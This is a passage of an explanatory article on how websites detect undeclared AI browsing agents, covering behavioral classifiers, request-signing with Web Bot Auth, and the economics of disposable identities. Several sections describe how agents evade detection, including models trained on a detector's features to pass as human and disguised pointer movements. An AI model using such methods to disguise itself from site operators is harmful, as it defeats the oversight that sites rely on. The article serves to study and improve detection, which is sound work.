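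These scores fell when the classifier was trained on two of the tasks and tested on the third. It scored between 0.63 and 0.80 on behavior alone, and at least 0.93 with browser features added. But the browser features may have helped partly by identifying the machines, because the agents ran on three lab computers and the agent makers' cloud machines, while each student used a different computer. On a real website, a customer and their agent may share a computer, so recognizing the machine would not tell them apart.

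Behavior also takes time to observe. The behavioral classifier needed about three minutes of activity to reach its best performance, and most agents had finished their tasks by then. With browser features added, it needed about one minute.

The same study compared FP-Agent with Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots. FP-Agent detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself. The researchers didn't test Cloudflare's paid service, and they trained FP-Agent on hundreds of visits from each of the seven agents, so the comparison is weak evidence of the best that Cloudflare can do. But a small site relying on the free controls would miss most of these agents.

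A site can also design its pages to expose differences in behavior. Kang and colleagues built a page with a button that appeared only when the pointer hovered over a panel, and a quiz in which hidden labels in the page's code contradicted the visible answers. An agent that reads the code might find the button without hovering, or pick the wrong answer. They combined behavior with network signals and separated six agents, people and older crawlers without error. After only three requests, when there was little behavior to observe, the F1 score was just above 0.6.

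The habits these studies measured come largely from the software that connects a model to the browser. Skyvern's code, for example, fills in all but the last 20 characters of a long text at once and then types the rest at fixed intervals. An operator could change that without improving the model, but most have had little reason to so far.

### Detectors trained without agents

Many bot detectors have only two labels, human and bot. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four such detectors on recorded human sessions and simulated bots. They tested the detectors on 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright, a common automation program. Three labeled 30.0, 34.5 and 39.1 percent of the agent sessions human, and the fourth labeled all of them bots. After the researchers retrained the detectors with agents as a third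 label, the detectors identified every agent in all 30 runs.

Agents more likely passed as human because the detectors had not been trained on agents than because they had only two labels. One detector with two labels caught every agent, and Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that a detector trained with agents labeled as bots would classify them as bots. A vendor can fix the problem with new training data, but will have to do so again when agents change. The researchers also conclude that two labels cannot represent three kinds of visitor, which is true if a site wants to treat agents differently from other bots.

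In this test, the retrained detector caught all 1,274 sessions in which the researchers disguised the agent's pointer movements. They tried four increasingly elaborate disguises, the last of which replayed the recorded movements of real people. Two measurements, how often the mouse sent movement signals and how much the length of clicks varied, were enough to find every agent. A physical mouse sends a steady stream of signals that Playwright doesn't produce, even when it copies a human path across the screen.

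The detector was therefore recognizing an automation tool, and the researchers say it would probably miss an agent that controlled the computer in another way. They also used only one model. Their human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, who had no reason to type or scroll, but detection still worked without the features that depended on typing and scrolling. However, a different system recorded the human sessions, so the detector may also have learned some of the differences between the recording systems.

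### Agents trained to imitate people

Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters More than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, tested what happens when a model is trained to behave like a person. They assembled CogCAPTCHA30, a set of 30 short tasks mostly from cognitive psychology. In one task, participants repeatedly choose among four decks of cards with different risks. The researchers looked at how participants arrived at their answers, including whether they stayed with a deck after a win.

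The study compared 97 people with 150 runs by agents based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents scored about as well as people on 13 of the 30 tasks. On those tasks, a classifier that saw only the scores did little better than guessing, with an average AUC of 0.55. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random agent as more machine-like than a random person, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that saw the process reached 0.88, which means it would still rank about one in eight agent-person pairs in the wrong order.

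The researchers then trained open models to imitate people on three of the tasks. Some models learned only to predict people's individual choices. Others also got a penalty whenever their overall pattern of play strayed from the human average on the features that the detector used. They never saw the detector's verdicts, but they were training on what it measured. The classifier judged the following shares of sessions to be human:

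| Model and test | Sessions judged human |
|---|---|
| Commercial agents without special training | 20% at most |
| Models trained on people's choices | 42% on average |
| Models trained on the detector's features | 66% on average |
| The same models, judged on other features of the same task | 39% on average |
| The same models, judged on a different task | 20% on average |

The best model trained on the detector's features passed as human in 90.5 percent of sessions. That advantage mostly disappeared when the task changed, which suggests that a site could restore detection by switching tasks. CAPTCHA designers relied on the same approach until general-purpose models could solve new puzzles without retraining. It is unclear whether imitation of human behavior will become equally general, but Centaur, a model trained on more than 10 million human choices from over 160 experiments, already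 passed in 44 percent of sessions.

Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents*, a summary by three of the researchers, concludes that the method is robust as long as the AI doesn't know how the detector will judge it. Roundtable has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the data support it for the models and tasks in the study. An attacker who can try a detector many times may still work out some of what it measures.

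Retraining helps the defender too. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell which of 14 models was running an agent, based on its clicks, scrolls, keypresses and timing. Random delays between actions made the classifiers much less accurate, but retraining on delayed visits restored most of the accuracy. The researchers knew which visits were delayed, but a website would have to find the agents it was missing before it could retrain on them.

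### Agents that no one has labeled

Most of these experiments tested detectors on the agents used to train them. Lugoloobi and colleagues also left out one model at a time and tested whether a classifier could recognize it as unfamiliar. The AUC was above 0.6 for most models, but one model scored as low as 0.38 on a shopping task, which is worse than chance. These results suggest that a service would often fail to notice that an agent was new. They don't show that an unfamiliar agent could pass as a person, since the classifier only had to separate new models from known ones.

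New agents appear often. HUMAN Security, a bot-management company, reports that OpenAI retired Atlas on August 9, 2026, and moved its browsing features into the ChatGPT desktop app. Atlas was one of the seven agents in the FP-Agent study. OpenAI's Codex first appeared in HUMAN's data that month and accounted for 7.3 percent of agent traffic.

A service can find an agent for which it has no fingerprint. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a recent case, using data from the security company Cequence. In September 2026, the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent, a new stream of automated traffic reached the websites of a large telecom carrier. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, completed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping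 carts while presenting themselves as ordinary desktop browsers.

A browser update exposed them. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but the share of this traffic using it rose from almost none to about 98 percent in roughly 48 hours. That pattern fits one operator updating a fleet of cloud browsers, not thousands of customers updating separately. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of these transactions as automated but not malicious, and the carrier then let the traffic continue under monitoring.

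This method needs no examples of the agent and no secret test, but it only works on a group. No visit's browser version was suspicious on its own, so the update would not have exposed a single agent on one person's laptop. The method also depended on a habit of the operator's that was unrelated to AI and that the operator could change. The evidence pointed to a shared operator but did not show which customers had sent the agents.

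### The cost of false alarms

Even an accurate detector can flag many people if agents are rare. Suppose a site gets one million visits and 2 percent of them come from undeclared agents. A detector that catches 95 percent of agent visits and wrongly flags 1 percent of human visits will flag 19,000 of the 20,000 agent visits and 9,800 of the 980,000 human visits. About one in three flagged visits will therefore come from a person.

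If a fraction π of visits come from agents, and the detector catches a fraction d of agents and wrongly flags a fraction f of people, then people make up (1 − π)f / (πd + (1 − π)f) of the flagged visits. In the table, d stays at 95 percent while π and f vary.

| Agents among visitors | People wrongly flagged | Agents caught | People flagged | People as a share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
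| 2% | 1% | 19,000 | 9,800 | 34% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 19,000 | 980 | 5% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 1,900 | 9,980 | 84% |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 1,900 | 998 | 34% |

The lower share of agents may be more accurate for many sites. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), summarizing a report by HUMAN Security, describes agent traffic as a tiny percentage of the total in 2025, despite rapid growth.

None of the experiments can establish a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1 percent. FP-Agent made no errors with its full set of features, but its test data contained only about 109 human sessions. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 2.7 percent would still have a 5 percent chance of making no errors on a sample that size. At a 2.7 percent rate, the site in the example would wrongly flag more than 26,000 people. The sample is weaker still because the sessions came from just 56 students. In the three-label tests by Choudhary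 and colleagues, the detectors mistook 0.7 to 1.5 percent of people for bots, so the 1 percent in the example is realistic.

False alarms may also affect the same people repeatedly. The clearest sign of an agent in the FP-Agent study was a pointer that never moved between clicks. Someone who navigates with a keyboard or a screen reader might look similar, and a password manager fills in forms without typing. Data from students completing set tasks are a poor guide to how often such false alarms would occur.

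A service can reduce false alarms by acting only on high scores, but then it misses more bots. Pogorelec reports that Cequence's behavioral analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorized login attempts at one consumer brand in 31 days, and that about 82 percent of that traffic had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. A site could instead show a CAPTCHA to everyone it flags, which would spare most people an outright block, but many current agents can solve CAPTCHAs.

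How a site treats the agents it correctly identifies also matters. Worley, an executive at the fraud-prevention company SEON, warns that shoppers who use agents now set off anti-bot systems, so a site that blocks all automation turns away paying customers. In 85 percent of a sample of 281,627 agent visits that Cequence examined in October 2026, the agent was only reading pages or comparing products. Cequence advises sites to judge visitors by what they do and to save extra checks for payments and account changes.

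That advice would help the shop described earlier only if the purchasing agent it banned started cancelling orders again. The shop might learn from a fingerprint that a visitor is using Comet or Skyvern, but other customers use the same software and leave much the same traces.

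## What does a signed request prove about an agent?

Unlike the evidence a bot-management service collects, a signed request requires the agent's cooperation, but it is much harder to fake. The main protocol for signing agents' requests is Web Bot Auth. It builds on RFC 9421, a general standard for signing messages sent over HTTP, the protocol browsers use to request web pages. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google wrote the current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026).

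### How signing and checking work

An agent's operator first generates a pair of keys. The private key stays secret and produces signatures, while the public key can only check them. The operator publishes the public key in a key directory, usually a small file at a fixed path on the operator's own domain. A site that fetches this file over an encrypted connection learns that whoever controls the domain endorses the key.

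When the agent requests a page, it adds three header fields, which are lines of information that travel with a request and that users don't normally see:

- Signature-Agent contains the address of the key directory.
- Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the times at which the signature was made and expires, an identifier for the key, and the label "web-bot-auth".
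- Signature contains the signature itself.

To produce the signature, the agent writes a text called the signature base, with one line for each covered part of the request and a last line for the parameters from Signature-Input. The signature of this text, b, is s = Sign(private key, b). The site builds its own version, b′, from the request it received and computes Verify(public key, b′, s). The check succeeds only if b′ is identical to b and the public key matches the private key.

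The draft requires a signature to cover the name of the site and little else. Covering the name stops a dishonest site from reusing a signature it receives on another site. But if an agent covers only the minimum, anyone who obtains the signature can attach it to any request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. They also advise agents that want a narrower signature to cover the path of the page and the method, which distinguishes fetching a page from submitting data. Even then, the signature doesn't cover the body of the request, where a purchase would typically list the items, unless the agent adds a digest of the body and signs that too.

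The site has to look up each key by both its directory address and its identifier. If the site used the identifier alone, an attacker could publish a key on their own domain, wait for the site to store it, and then sign requests with it while naming OpenAI's domain in Signature-Agent. The site would find a matching key and credit the requests to OpenAI. OpenAI could not stop this by changing its own directory, because the site would never check that directory.

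Sometimes a site can't complete the check, for example because the directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat such a request as unverified rather than invalid, and to pass it to their usual bot management.

### A request from ChatGPT

In August 2025, Simon Willison, a software developer, examined the headers of a request from ChatGPT's agent. Its user-agent string was that of Chrome, but the request also contained the three signature fields:

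| Part of the request | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | OpenAI's domain chatgpt.com | Shows where to find the key directory |
| Covered parts | Site name, method, path, Signature-Agent | Limit where someone could reuse the signature |
| Created | August 4, 2025, 20:53:58 UTC | Starts the period of validity |
| Expires | One hour later | Ends it |
| Key identifier | A string beginning "otMqcj" | Selects a key from the directory |
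| Nonce | A long random string | Lets the site notice a repeated signature |

A site that received this request would first confirm that the hour had not passed. It would then fetch OpenAI's directory, unless it had a recent copy, and find the key with that identifier. It would then rebuild the signature base from its own name, the method, the path and the Signature-Agent field, and use the key to check the signature against that base.

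Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* describes a request that reached a different website three days earlier. It had the same key identifier, which matched a key OpenAI had published, and was also valid for an hour. The signed fields in both requests pointed to OpenAI, but neither request identified the customer who had sent the agent.

### What impersonators can no longer do

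Fake search-engine crawlers exploited the fact that anyone can copy a user-agent string, and Web Bot Auth fixes this weakness. Sites could already compare a visitor's IP address with a list published by the operator, but Cloudflare points out that several companies may share an address and that addresses change with infrastructure. Meunier and Major also consider an agent that shares a secret password with every website. This would be impractical beyond a few partners, and each additional site holding the secret would make it harder to protect. A public key avoids this problem because it lets a site check signatures but not produce them.

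In October 2026, attackers trying to log in to accounts at an online marketplace made 414,210 visits under the name of a known AI agent. A site that welcomes the agent might let such visits through with fewer checks.

Signature checking would have exposed the false name. The attackers could have copied the agent's Signature-Agent field, but they couldn't have produced a valid signature without the agent's private key. They could have signed with their own key, but then they would have had to name their own domain. A signature they captured from the real agent on another site would have failed at the marketplace, because it would have covered the other site's name.

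This defense depends on the real agent signing all its requests and on the marketplace knowing that it does. Otherwise, a missing signature could mean only that the agent doesn't always sign. Operators can prevent this confusion by announcing whether their agents sign every request. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, a help page for website owners, explains that the product's cloud browser signs its outbound requests.

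The marketplace would have learned that the visitors were not the agent they claimed to be, but not who they were. The attackers could have returned the next day posing as ordinary browsers, and the marketplace would have needed bot management to detect them. They could also have opened accounts with the real agent's operator and told the agent to try the stolen passwords. Unless the operator or the model refused, every attempt would have carried a valid signature.

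### What a valid signature leaves open

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature shows that someone holding a key published at a particular address signed the covered parts of the request. They add that the signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorized the request.

Companies that sell agent services have sometimes claimed that signed requests prove more than they do. Browserbase, which runs cloud browsers for AI agents, announced that Web Bot Auth would let it "assert the good intentions of our customer's agents in a cryptographically secure way." The cryptography proves only that Browserbase made the assertion. The assertion is only as reliable as Browserbase's vetting of its customers, and the signature contains no evidence of how careful that vetting is.

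A signature is more useful for keeping a record of past behavior. Meunier and Major's first objective is continuity, which means a site can tell it is dealing with the same party as before. Cloudflare already uses this. Its *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced that the company would keep checking whether the bots it has verified obey robots.txt and slow down when a site returns the code for too many requests. However, an operator with a bad record can abandon its address and set up another. Meunier and Major state that the protocol doesn't try to prevent this, because they designed it for honest clients that want sites to recognize them.

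A site learns even less from a missing signature. Most browsers don't sign their requests, so an unsigned request may come from a person, an undeclared agent or a crawler built before the protocol. The draft warns sites against treating a missing signature as evidence that a visitor is human, automated or evasive.

### Stolen keys

Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key. An operator whose key is stolen can delete it from the directory, but sites keep copies of directories to avoid fetching them for every request. In the draft's sample directory, a site may keep its copy for 24 hours. Suppose a site fetches the directory at nine in the morning, a thief steals the key at ten, and the operator deletes it at eleven. The site may go on accepting the thief's requests as the operator's until nine the next day.

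If a key is stolen, the operator has no way to warn sites before their copies of the key directory expire. Short-lived signatures limit the harm from a copied signature, but a thief who has the key can make new ones. The operator can shorten how long a stolen key works by making those copies expire sooner, but sites will then request the directory more often.

An honest operator keeps its reputation when it replaces a key, because Web Bot Auth identifies it by its directory's address, not by the key. The operator publishes the new key alongside the old one, then removes the old one. Sites should attach bans to the address too, since a ban on a key would lapse as soon as the operator replaced it.

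### Many users behind one signature

Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, an entry in its public directory of bots, labels the agent an "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it. Suppose a user has the agent place and cancel hundreds of orders at a small shop. The shop can verify that the visits came through OpenAI, but if it blocks OpenAI's address, it also turns away every other customer who uses the agent. Cloudflare made the same point in an earlier post, using the example of innocent customers trying to order pizza.

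The protocol could give each user a key, but Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to individuals because websites could use them for tracking. They also leave user authentication and delegation (proof that a user has authorized an agent to act) outside the protocol. Other groups at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, are working on delegation. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) writes that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, and asks what this identification means for the people behind the agents.

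On November 5, 2026, Cloudflare published a position paper, *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)*. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) summarizes it. The paper deals mainly with agents that run in the cloud, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. Its central principle is that a website and its user should keep the same business relationship and security responsibilities when the user acts through an agent. The website should therefore be able to recognize the user and hold them accountable as if they had visited directly.

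The paper also described controls that Cloudflare's customers could use that week. One is a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one abusive account behind a shared agent without affecting the agent's other users. (A hash is a string computed from data, such as an account number, in a way that is hard to reverse.) With it, the shop could block only the customer who cancels orders.

A shop that requires customers to log in already knows whose account an agent is using, so it gains less from such an ID. The benefit is larger on sites without accounts, and in login attacks. If one person told a signed agent to try thousands of stolen passwords, each attempt would target a different account, but all would come from the same user of the agent.

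An ID like this depends on the operator, since only the operator knows which of its customers gave the instruction. It also lasts no longer than the customer's account, so if the banned customer can open a second account with the operator, the shop will presumably see a second ID. Using the same ID on every site would reduce privacy by letting sites combine their records of a user, but if the ID differed from site to site, one site's ban would be no use to another.

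Cloudflare wants open standards for this and announced a coalition for Trusted Agent Delegation to take the work to standards bodies. Rijo notes that the announcement didn't name the coalition's members.

### Who signs and who checks

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. It became an official working-group draft on September 1, 2026, according to the IETF's page for the document. The group has therefore taken responsibility for it, but that does not mean it has agreed on the final text. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), written by engineers at Cloudflare and Amazon, proposes adding a card on which an operator would describe its agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. The operator writes the card, so a site would still have to decide whether to believe it.

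Large companies are already signing and checking requests, though the standard isn't final. OpenAI signs its cloud browser's requests and tells website owners how to admit them through Cloudflare and HUMAN Security. The explainer *web-bot-auth* reports that Google is experimenting with signatures, and that Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud division and the hosting company Vercel check them.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both adapt Web Bot Auth for shopping agents. In Visa's version, a label in the signature shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. A merchant that accepts such an agent relies on the card network's judgment of it as well as on the signature.

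Most agents still arrive without a verified identity, as the Arkose Labs figures showed.

### When declaring leads to a block

Many agents don't declare themselves because a website can use the declaration to block them. This is probably what happened to Manus in the FP-Agent study. A signature doesn't guarantee admission either. Turnstile stopped ChatGPT Agent in the honeypot tests, although the agent's requests had carried signatures since at least August 2025. The cause may have been something else about the visit, such as its data-center address.

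Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is the clearest example. Perplexity could expect Comet's assistant to be blocked if a user-agent string identified it. After Perplexity declined to use one, Amazon's lawsuit accused it of computer fraud for not revealing when Comet was shopping for a person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* (2026).

Amazon had commercial reasons to want to know when an agent was visiting. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports Amazon's argument that Comet degraded the shopping experience and created privacy vulnerabilities, and that Amazon had to filter out AI-generated ad views before charging advertisers. The complaint about ad views applies to any shopping agent, even an honest one, because the agent is not a shopper the ad might persuade.

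The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction mainly because it attributed the access to the user rather than to Perplexity. Retail Insight Network reported that the court also found that the other factors for an injunction, including irreparable harm and the public interest, favored Perplexity. The court limited its ruling to the facts before it and sent the case back to the district court, so the decision is not a final judgment on Comet and doesn't establish a general right to send agents to websites that ban them. Constantin reported that Amazon has since taken Perplexity back to court.

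The ruling makes it less risky to send an undeclared agent, at least for operators whose agents work like Comet's. Comet's assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions. A court could rule differently on an agent that visits websites from its operator's servers instead of the customer's own browser.

Signing is also harder for agents like Comet's. An operator can guard a private key on its own servers, but if it put the same key in every customer's browser, someone would probably extract it. Perplexity could avoid this by signing on its servers, which the assistant contacts anyway, or by giving each copy of the browser its own key. Separate keys would come close to identifying individuals, which Meunier and Major want to avoid.

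A simple model shows when an operator gains from declaring its agent. Let V be the value of a completed visit and a the chance that a site admits the agent if it declares itself. If it doesn't, let d be the chance that the site detects and blocks it, and c the expected cost of hiding, such as lawsuits or lost reputation. Let g be any extra value that sites offer to declared agents. Declaring pays when

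a(V + g) > (1 − d)V − c.

Suppose that hiding has no cost, sites admit declared agents half the time, and they catch one undeclared agent in five. Declaring is then the better choice only if g is more than 60 percent of V. If sites caught half of all undeclared agents, declaring and hiding would be equally good even with no extra benefit. On a site that blocks every declared agent, as Amazon planned to do with Comet, a is zero and the extra benefit makes no difference. The operator will then declare its agent only if hiding costs more than the expected gain.

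### Making it worthwhile to sign

Sites can raise a and g by giving signed agents better access. Google's *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), a presentation to the IETF, describes AI agents as "guilty by association" because anti-abuse systems focus largely on detecting automation, and concludes that agents will need special treatment to succeed. It also describes the incentives as aligned, because users want to automate tasks and sites want those users. This is plausible for a hotel that earns the same whether a person or an agent makes the booking, but less so for Amazon, which also earns money from ads, or for a publisher that depends on them. One of Cloudflare's new controls lets a site block some agents only on pages with ads, which might persuade such sites to admit agents elsewhere.

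Another proposal is to build separate channels for agents. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes search functions and other interfaces that would let an agent find information, book a table or renew a subscription without clicking through pages designed for people. Such a channel can be faster and less error-prone for the agent, and the site can ask for a signature before giving access. But an agent will use it only if it offers roughly what the ordinary site does. If a shop left its discounts out of the agent channel, a user who wanted the lowest price would have a reason to send an undeclared agent to the ordinary pages.

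Sites can also make hiding less attractive by restricting unsigned traffic. specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*, a guide for developers, lists blocking all such traffic as a common mistake because it would lock out most ordinary browsers. A site could instead ask for a signature only where it suspects automation. Edge's *Verified Agents* describes a product that works this way and reserves its aggressive treatment for undeclared automation. This raises d only as far as the site can detect undeclared agents, many of which currently get through. People whom the detector mistakes for agents also can't comply, because they have no key to sign with.

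If a site blocks agents that sign their requests and ignores those that don't, it will log fewer declared agents but may have just as many agents as before. This rule punishes honesty the most, and a site can change it fairly easily.

### Who decides which signatures count

Anyone with a domain can publish a key and start signing requests without permission. But most websites won't examine thousands of unfamiliar operators themselves. They will rely on a list that someone else maintains, which for many sites will be Cloudflare's. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* set out the original conditions for its category of signed agents: end users generally direct the agent, the platform signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, and the agent complies with Cloudflare's policy. Cloudflare has since merged this category into its directory of verified bots and agents, and operators submit their bots to the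 directory through Cloudflare's dashboard.

Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports the protocol but objects to this program as centralized and curated. A small developer's signature can be technically as good as OpenAI's but brings no benefit until Cloudflare approves the agent. This particularly affects people who run agents on their own machines, whom Chan and colleagues wanted to protect. Cloudflare also has several interests at once. One of its engineers co-wrote the draft, and the company maintains the list, sells bot management and is assembling the coalition for delegation standards. Search Engine Journal raises a similar concern about PACT, another protocol for managing trust in agents, which it expects to give Cloudflare more control over the infrastructure that agents use.

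Websites don't have to follow Cloudflare's approvals. OpenAI tells site owners how to write their own rule to admit its browser, and a site could presumably write one to block it. The draft doesn't prevent competing lists either, since anyone can compile the addresses of key directories. But small sites rarely write such rules, so defaults matter to them, and some of the controls cost money. A site needs an Enterprise plan with Bot Management to use the Cloudflare setting that shows whether a request came from a signed agent.

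Opening the list to everyone would remove the gatekeeper, but also the only obstacle to a banned operator's return. If the shop gave every signed agent the same access, the operator it banned for cancelling orders could buy a new domain for a few dollars and return the same afternoon, because the new domain's signatures would be valid from the first request.

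## Why do fresh identities defeat bans and reputations?

A banned operator can return under a new domain because the ban covers only the old name. Ford and Strauss, two researchers at MIT, argue that people usually escape accountability online because their identities are disposable, not because they are anonymous. Someone who loses an email account for spamming can open another. Most of the theory on this problem dates from 1992 to 2005, when computer scientists and economists were studying junk mail, file-sharing networks and online auctions.

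### One party, many names

Peer-to-peer networks often store copies of a file on several computers so that one dishonest or broken machine does no harm. This works only if the computers belong to different parties. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* examines whether a network can ensure they do when its members start out as strangers.

In the model, each participant presents one or more identities to the others. Honest participants follow the rules and present one identity each, while attackers can do anything their resources allow. Everyone communicates by broadcasting messages over a shared network, and nobody can inspect anyone else's machine. The network otherwise favors honest participants more than a real one would, because every message arrives within a fixed time and anyone can use public-key cryptography. This strengthens the negative results, since an attack that succeeds here should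 also succeed in a worse network.

Without an authority to vouch for newcomers, a participant can test a new identity directly or rely on identities it has already accepted. A direct test must be a task that two separate parties could complete but one could not, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. The weakest honest participant must be able to pass, which limits how hard the puzzles can be. An attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can therefore present at least ρ identities, rounded down (Lemma 1). For example, an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the slowest laptop can pass as 50 parties.

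Douceur describes tests that could, in theory, limit the attacker to that number. In one, the tester sends each identity its own random number y. The identity has to find values x and z such that a hash of x, y and z together ends in n zeros. Each additional zero doubles the expected work, but the tester can check an answer in one step.

The limit holds only if all identities take the test at the same time. By Lemma 2, a participant that tests identities at different times may accept any number of them from a single attacker, who passes once, frees the computer and passes again under another name. Websites that test visitors as they sign up have this problem. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for pieces of the data that each identity is supposed to hold. But such a test would tie up most of an honest participant's disk for as long as it continued.

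The other two lemmas deal with vouching. Suppose a participant accepts any identity that q accepted identities vouch for. By Lemma 3, a group F of attackers can then present any number of identities if the group has at least q members, or if its combined resources match those of q + |F| minimally capable participants. Once the group controls q accepted identities, it can use them to vouch for as many others as it wants.

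Lemma 4 shows that a single attacker with minimal resources can present g = ⌊|C|/q⌋ identities if the honest participants, the set C, run their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest participants and q = 10 required vouchers, the attacker divides the participants into 100 groups of ten and passes each group's test under a different name. Each of the 100 names then has ten honest vouchers. A network that could survive with a third of its identities bad would now be in danger if one participant in 300 were bad.

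### What the result says about central authorities

Douceur concludes that a network without a central authority can rule out Sybil attacks only under extreme conditions. All participants would need nearly equal resources, and they would have to test all identities at the same time across the whole network. If they accepted identities on the word of others, they would have to require more vouchers for each identity than there are attackers.

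The claim that no large network can meet these conditions is a judgment, unlike the lemmas, which have proofs. It seems safe to accept for the internet, where one participant may have a phone and another a data center. Still, *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, which categorizes 90 papers, found that resource tests were the most commonly proposed defense.

The result doesn't apply to parties that already know each other. A shop that has contracts with ten suppliers knows they are ten companies, whatever keys they use.

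A network's designers can also rely on an authority without paying much attention to it. CFS, a storage system, identified each computer partly by a hash of its IP address, so it depended on the organization that allocates those addresses. Douceur warned that a proposed privacy feature for the newer IPv6 addresses would undo much of the central allocation that CFS assumed.

### Why newcomers have to be distrusted

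A party escaping a bad record needs only one identity at a time, so even a perfect defense against Sybil attacks in a peer-to-peer network might not stop it. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) recounts a press report about a woman who invented an illness in an online support group for people with eating disorders. After the members found out, she moved on to other groups with new stories. In a similar case, someone called Kim deceived a group of about 400 parents of premature babies. The parents then agreed to let a coordinator verify members, and the suspicion put off some innocent newcomers.

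Friedman and Resnick study this with a game in which players are paired at random each round. Each player either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheaters get 0. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the victim loses 1. After every round a fraction α of the players leave, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the full record of any name, but a player can take a new name for free and then looks exactly like a newcomer.

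When names are permanent, players can easily sustain cooperation by cheating anyone who cheated in the previous round and cooperating with everyone else. This fails when players can take new names at will, because a cheater can return as a newcomer and get full trust again. Players could instead agree to stop cooperating forever as soon as anyone cheats, but then a single vandal or mistyped key would end cooperation for everybody.

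The solution that survives such mistakes is to let veterans sometimes cheat newcomers. Newcomers cooperate anyway because they want to become veterans. A cheater who takes a new name becomes a newcomer again and faces the same treatment. In a large population where a tenth of the players leave each round and mistakes are rare, veterans need to cheat newcomers in only about 58 percent of rounds.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing) does significantly better if the population is large and has a small but steady rate of mistakes or malice. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95 when α is 0.1. The loss is small overall, but it falls first on newcomers, most of whom are honest. Veterans gain from the newcomers' dues, and newcomers recover only part of those dues when they become veterans.

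In practice, the dues for newcomers are usually milder. A seller on eBay might wait for a new buyer's check to clear but ship to an established buyer immediately. Among people who traded playing cards online, a trader without a record had to send cards first and hope the other trader would send theirs.

### How long the dues have to last

A simpler version of the game shows how much distrust of newcomers is enough to deter cheating. A veteran who cooperates earns 1 per round. A veteran who cheats earns 2 once, then has to take a new name and earns 0 for k rounds as a newcomer. Players also discount future rewards, so with a discount factor δ of 0.9, a reward in the next round is worth 90 percent of the same reward now.

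Cheating therefore gains a veteran 2 − 1 = 1 immediately. The veteran then loses 1 in each of the next k rounds, which is worth

δ + δ² + … + δᵏ = δ(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ).

A cheater gains 1 and loses 0.9 to one round of dues, so cheating is still worthwhile. With two rounds, the loss is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, which exceeds the gain. The table also shows the loss from the same dues for an honest newcomer, whose dues start one round earlier relative to the decision to join.

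| Rounds of dues | Loss to a cheater who starts over | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 3.69 | 4.10 |
| 10 | 5.86 | 6.51 |
| No end | 9.00 | 10.00 |

The cheater's loss is always 90 percent of the newcomer's loss. A longer dues period deters more cheating, but it also increases the loss for every honest newcomer.

The last row also shows how much someone who can't get a new name loses from a permanent ban. If one act of cheating gains more than 9, neither dues nor a ban will deter it, so an operator that could make enough from a single fraud wouldn't care about its reputation. Impatience has a similar effect. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), a lecture course that uses the same payoffs, shows that reputation can sustain cooperation if δ is at least 1/2. Below that, the gain of 1 from cheating outweighs even the permanent loss of all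 future earnings.

### Stockpiled identities

The worked example assumes that a cheater starts the dues for a new name only after getting caught. But if the dues consist only of waiting, a party can wait under several names at once. A veteran who has already waited the two rounds under a spare name can cheat, switch to the spare and lose nothing.

With three names, the party can cheat in every round. It cheats under one name, discards it and starts a replacement, which is ready by the time the other two have been used. It earns 2 per round while an honest veteran earns 1. If the site extends the dues to 100 rounds, the party needs 101 names and a longer initial wait, during which it can keep earning honestly under an established name.

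The cost of keeping each name limits a stockpile. At c per round, a name that waits k rounds costs about kc, ignoring discounting, so preparing it is worthwhile as long as kc is less than the gain from cheating. When a key is free, even a long waiting period adds almost nothing to this cost.

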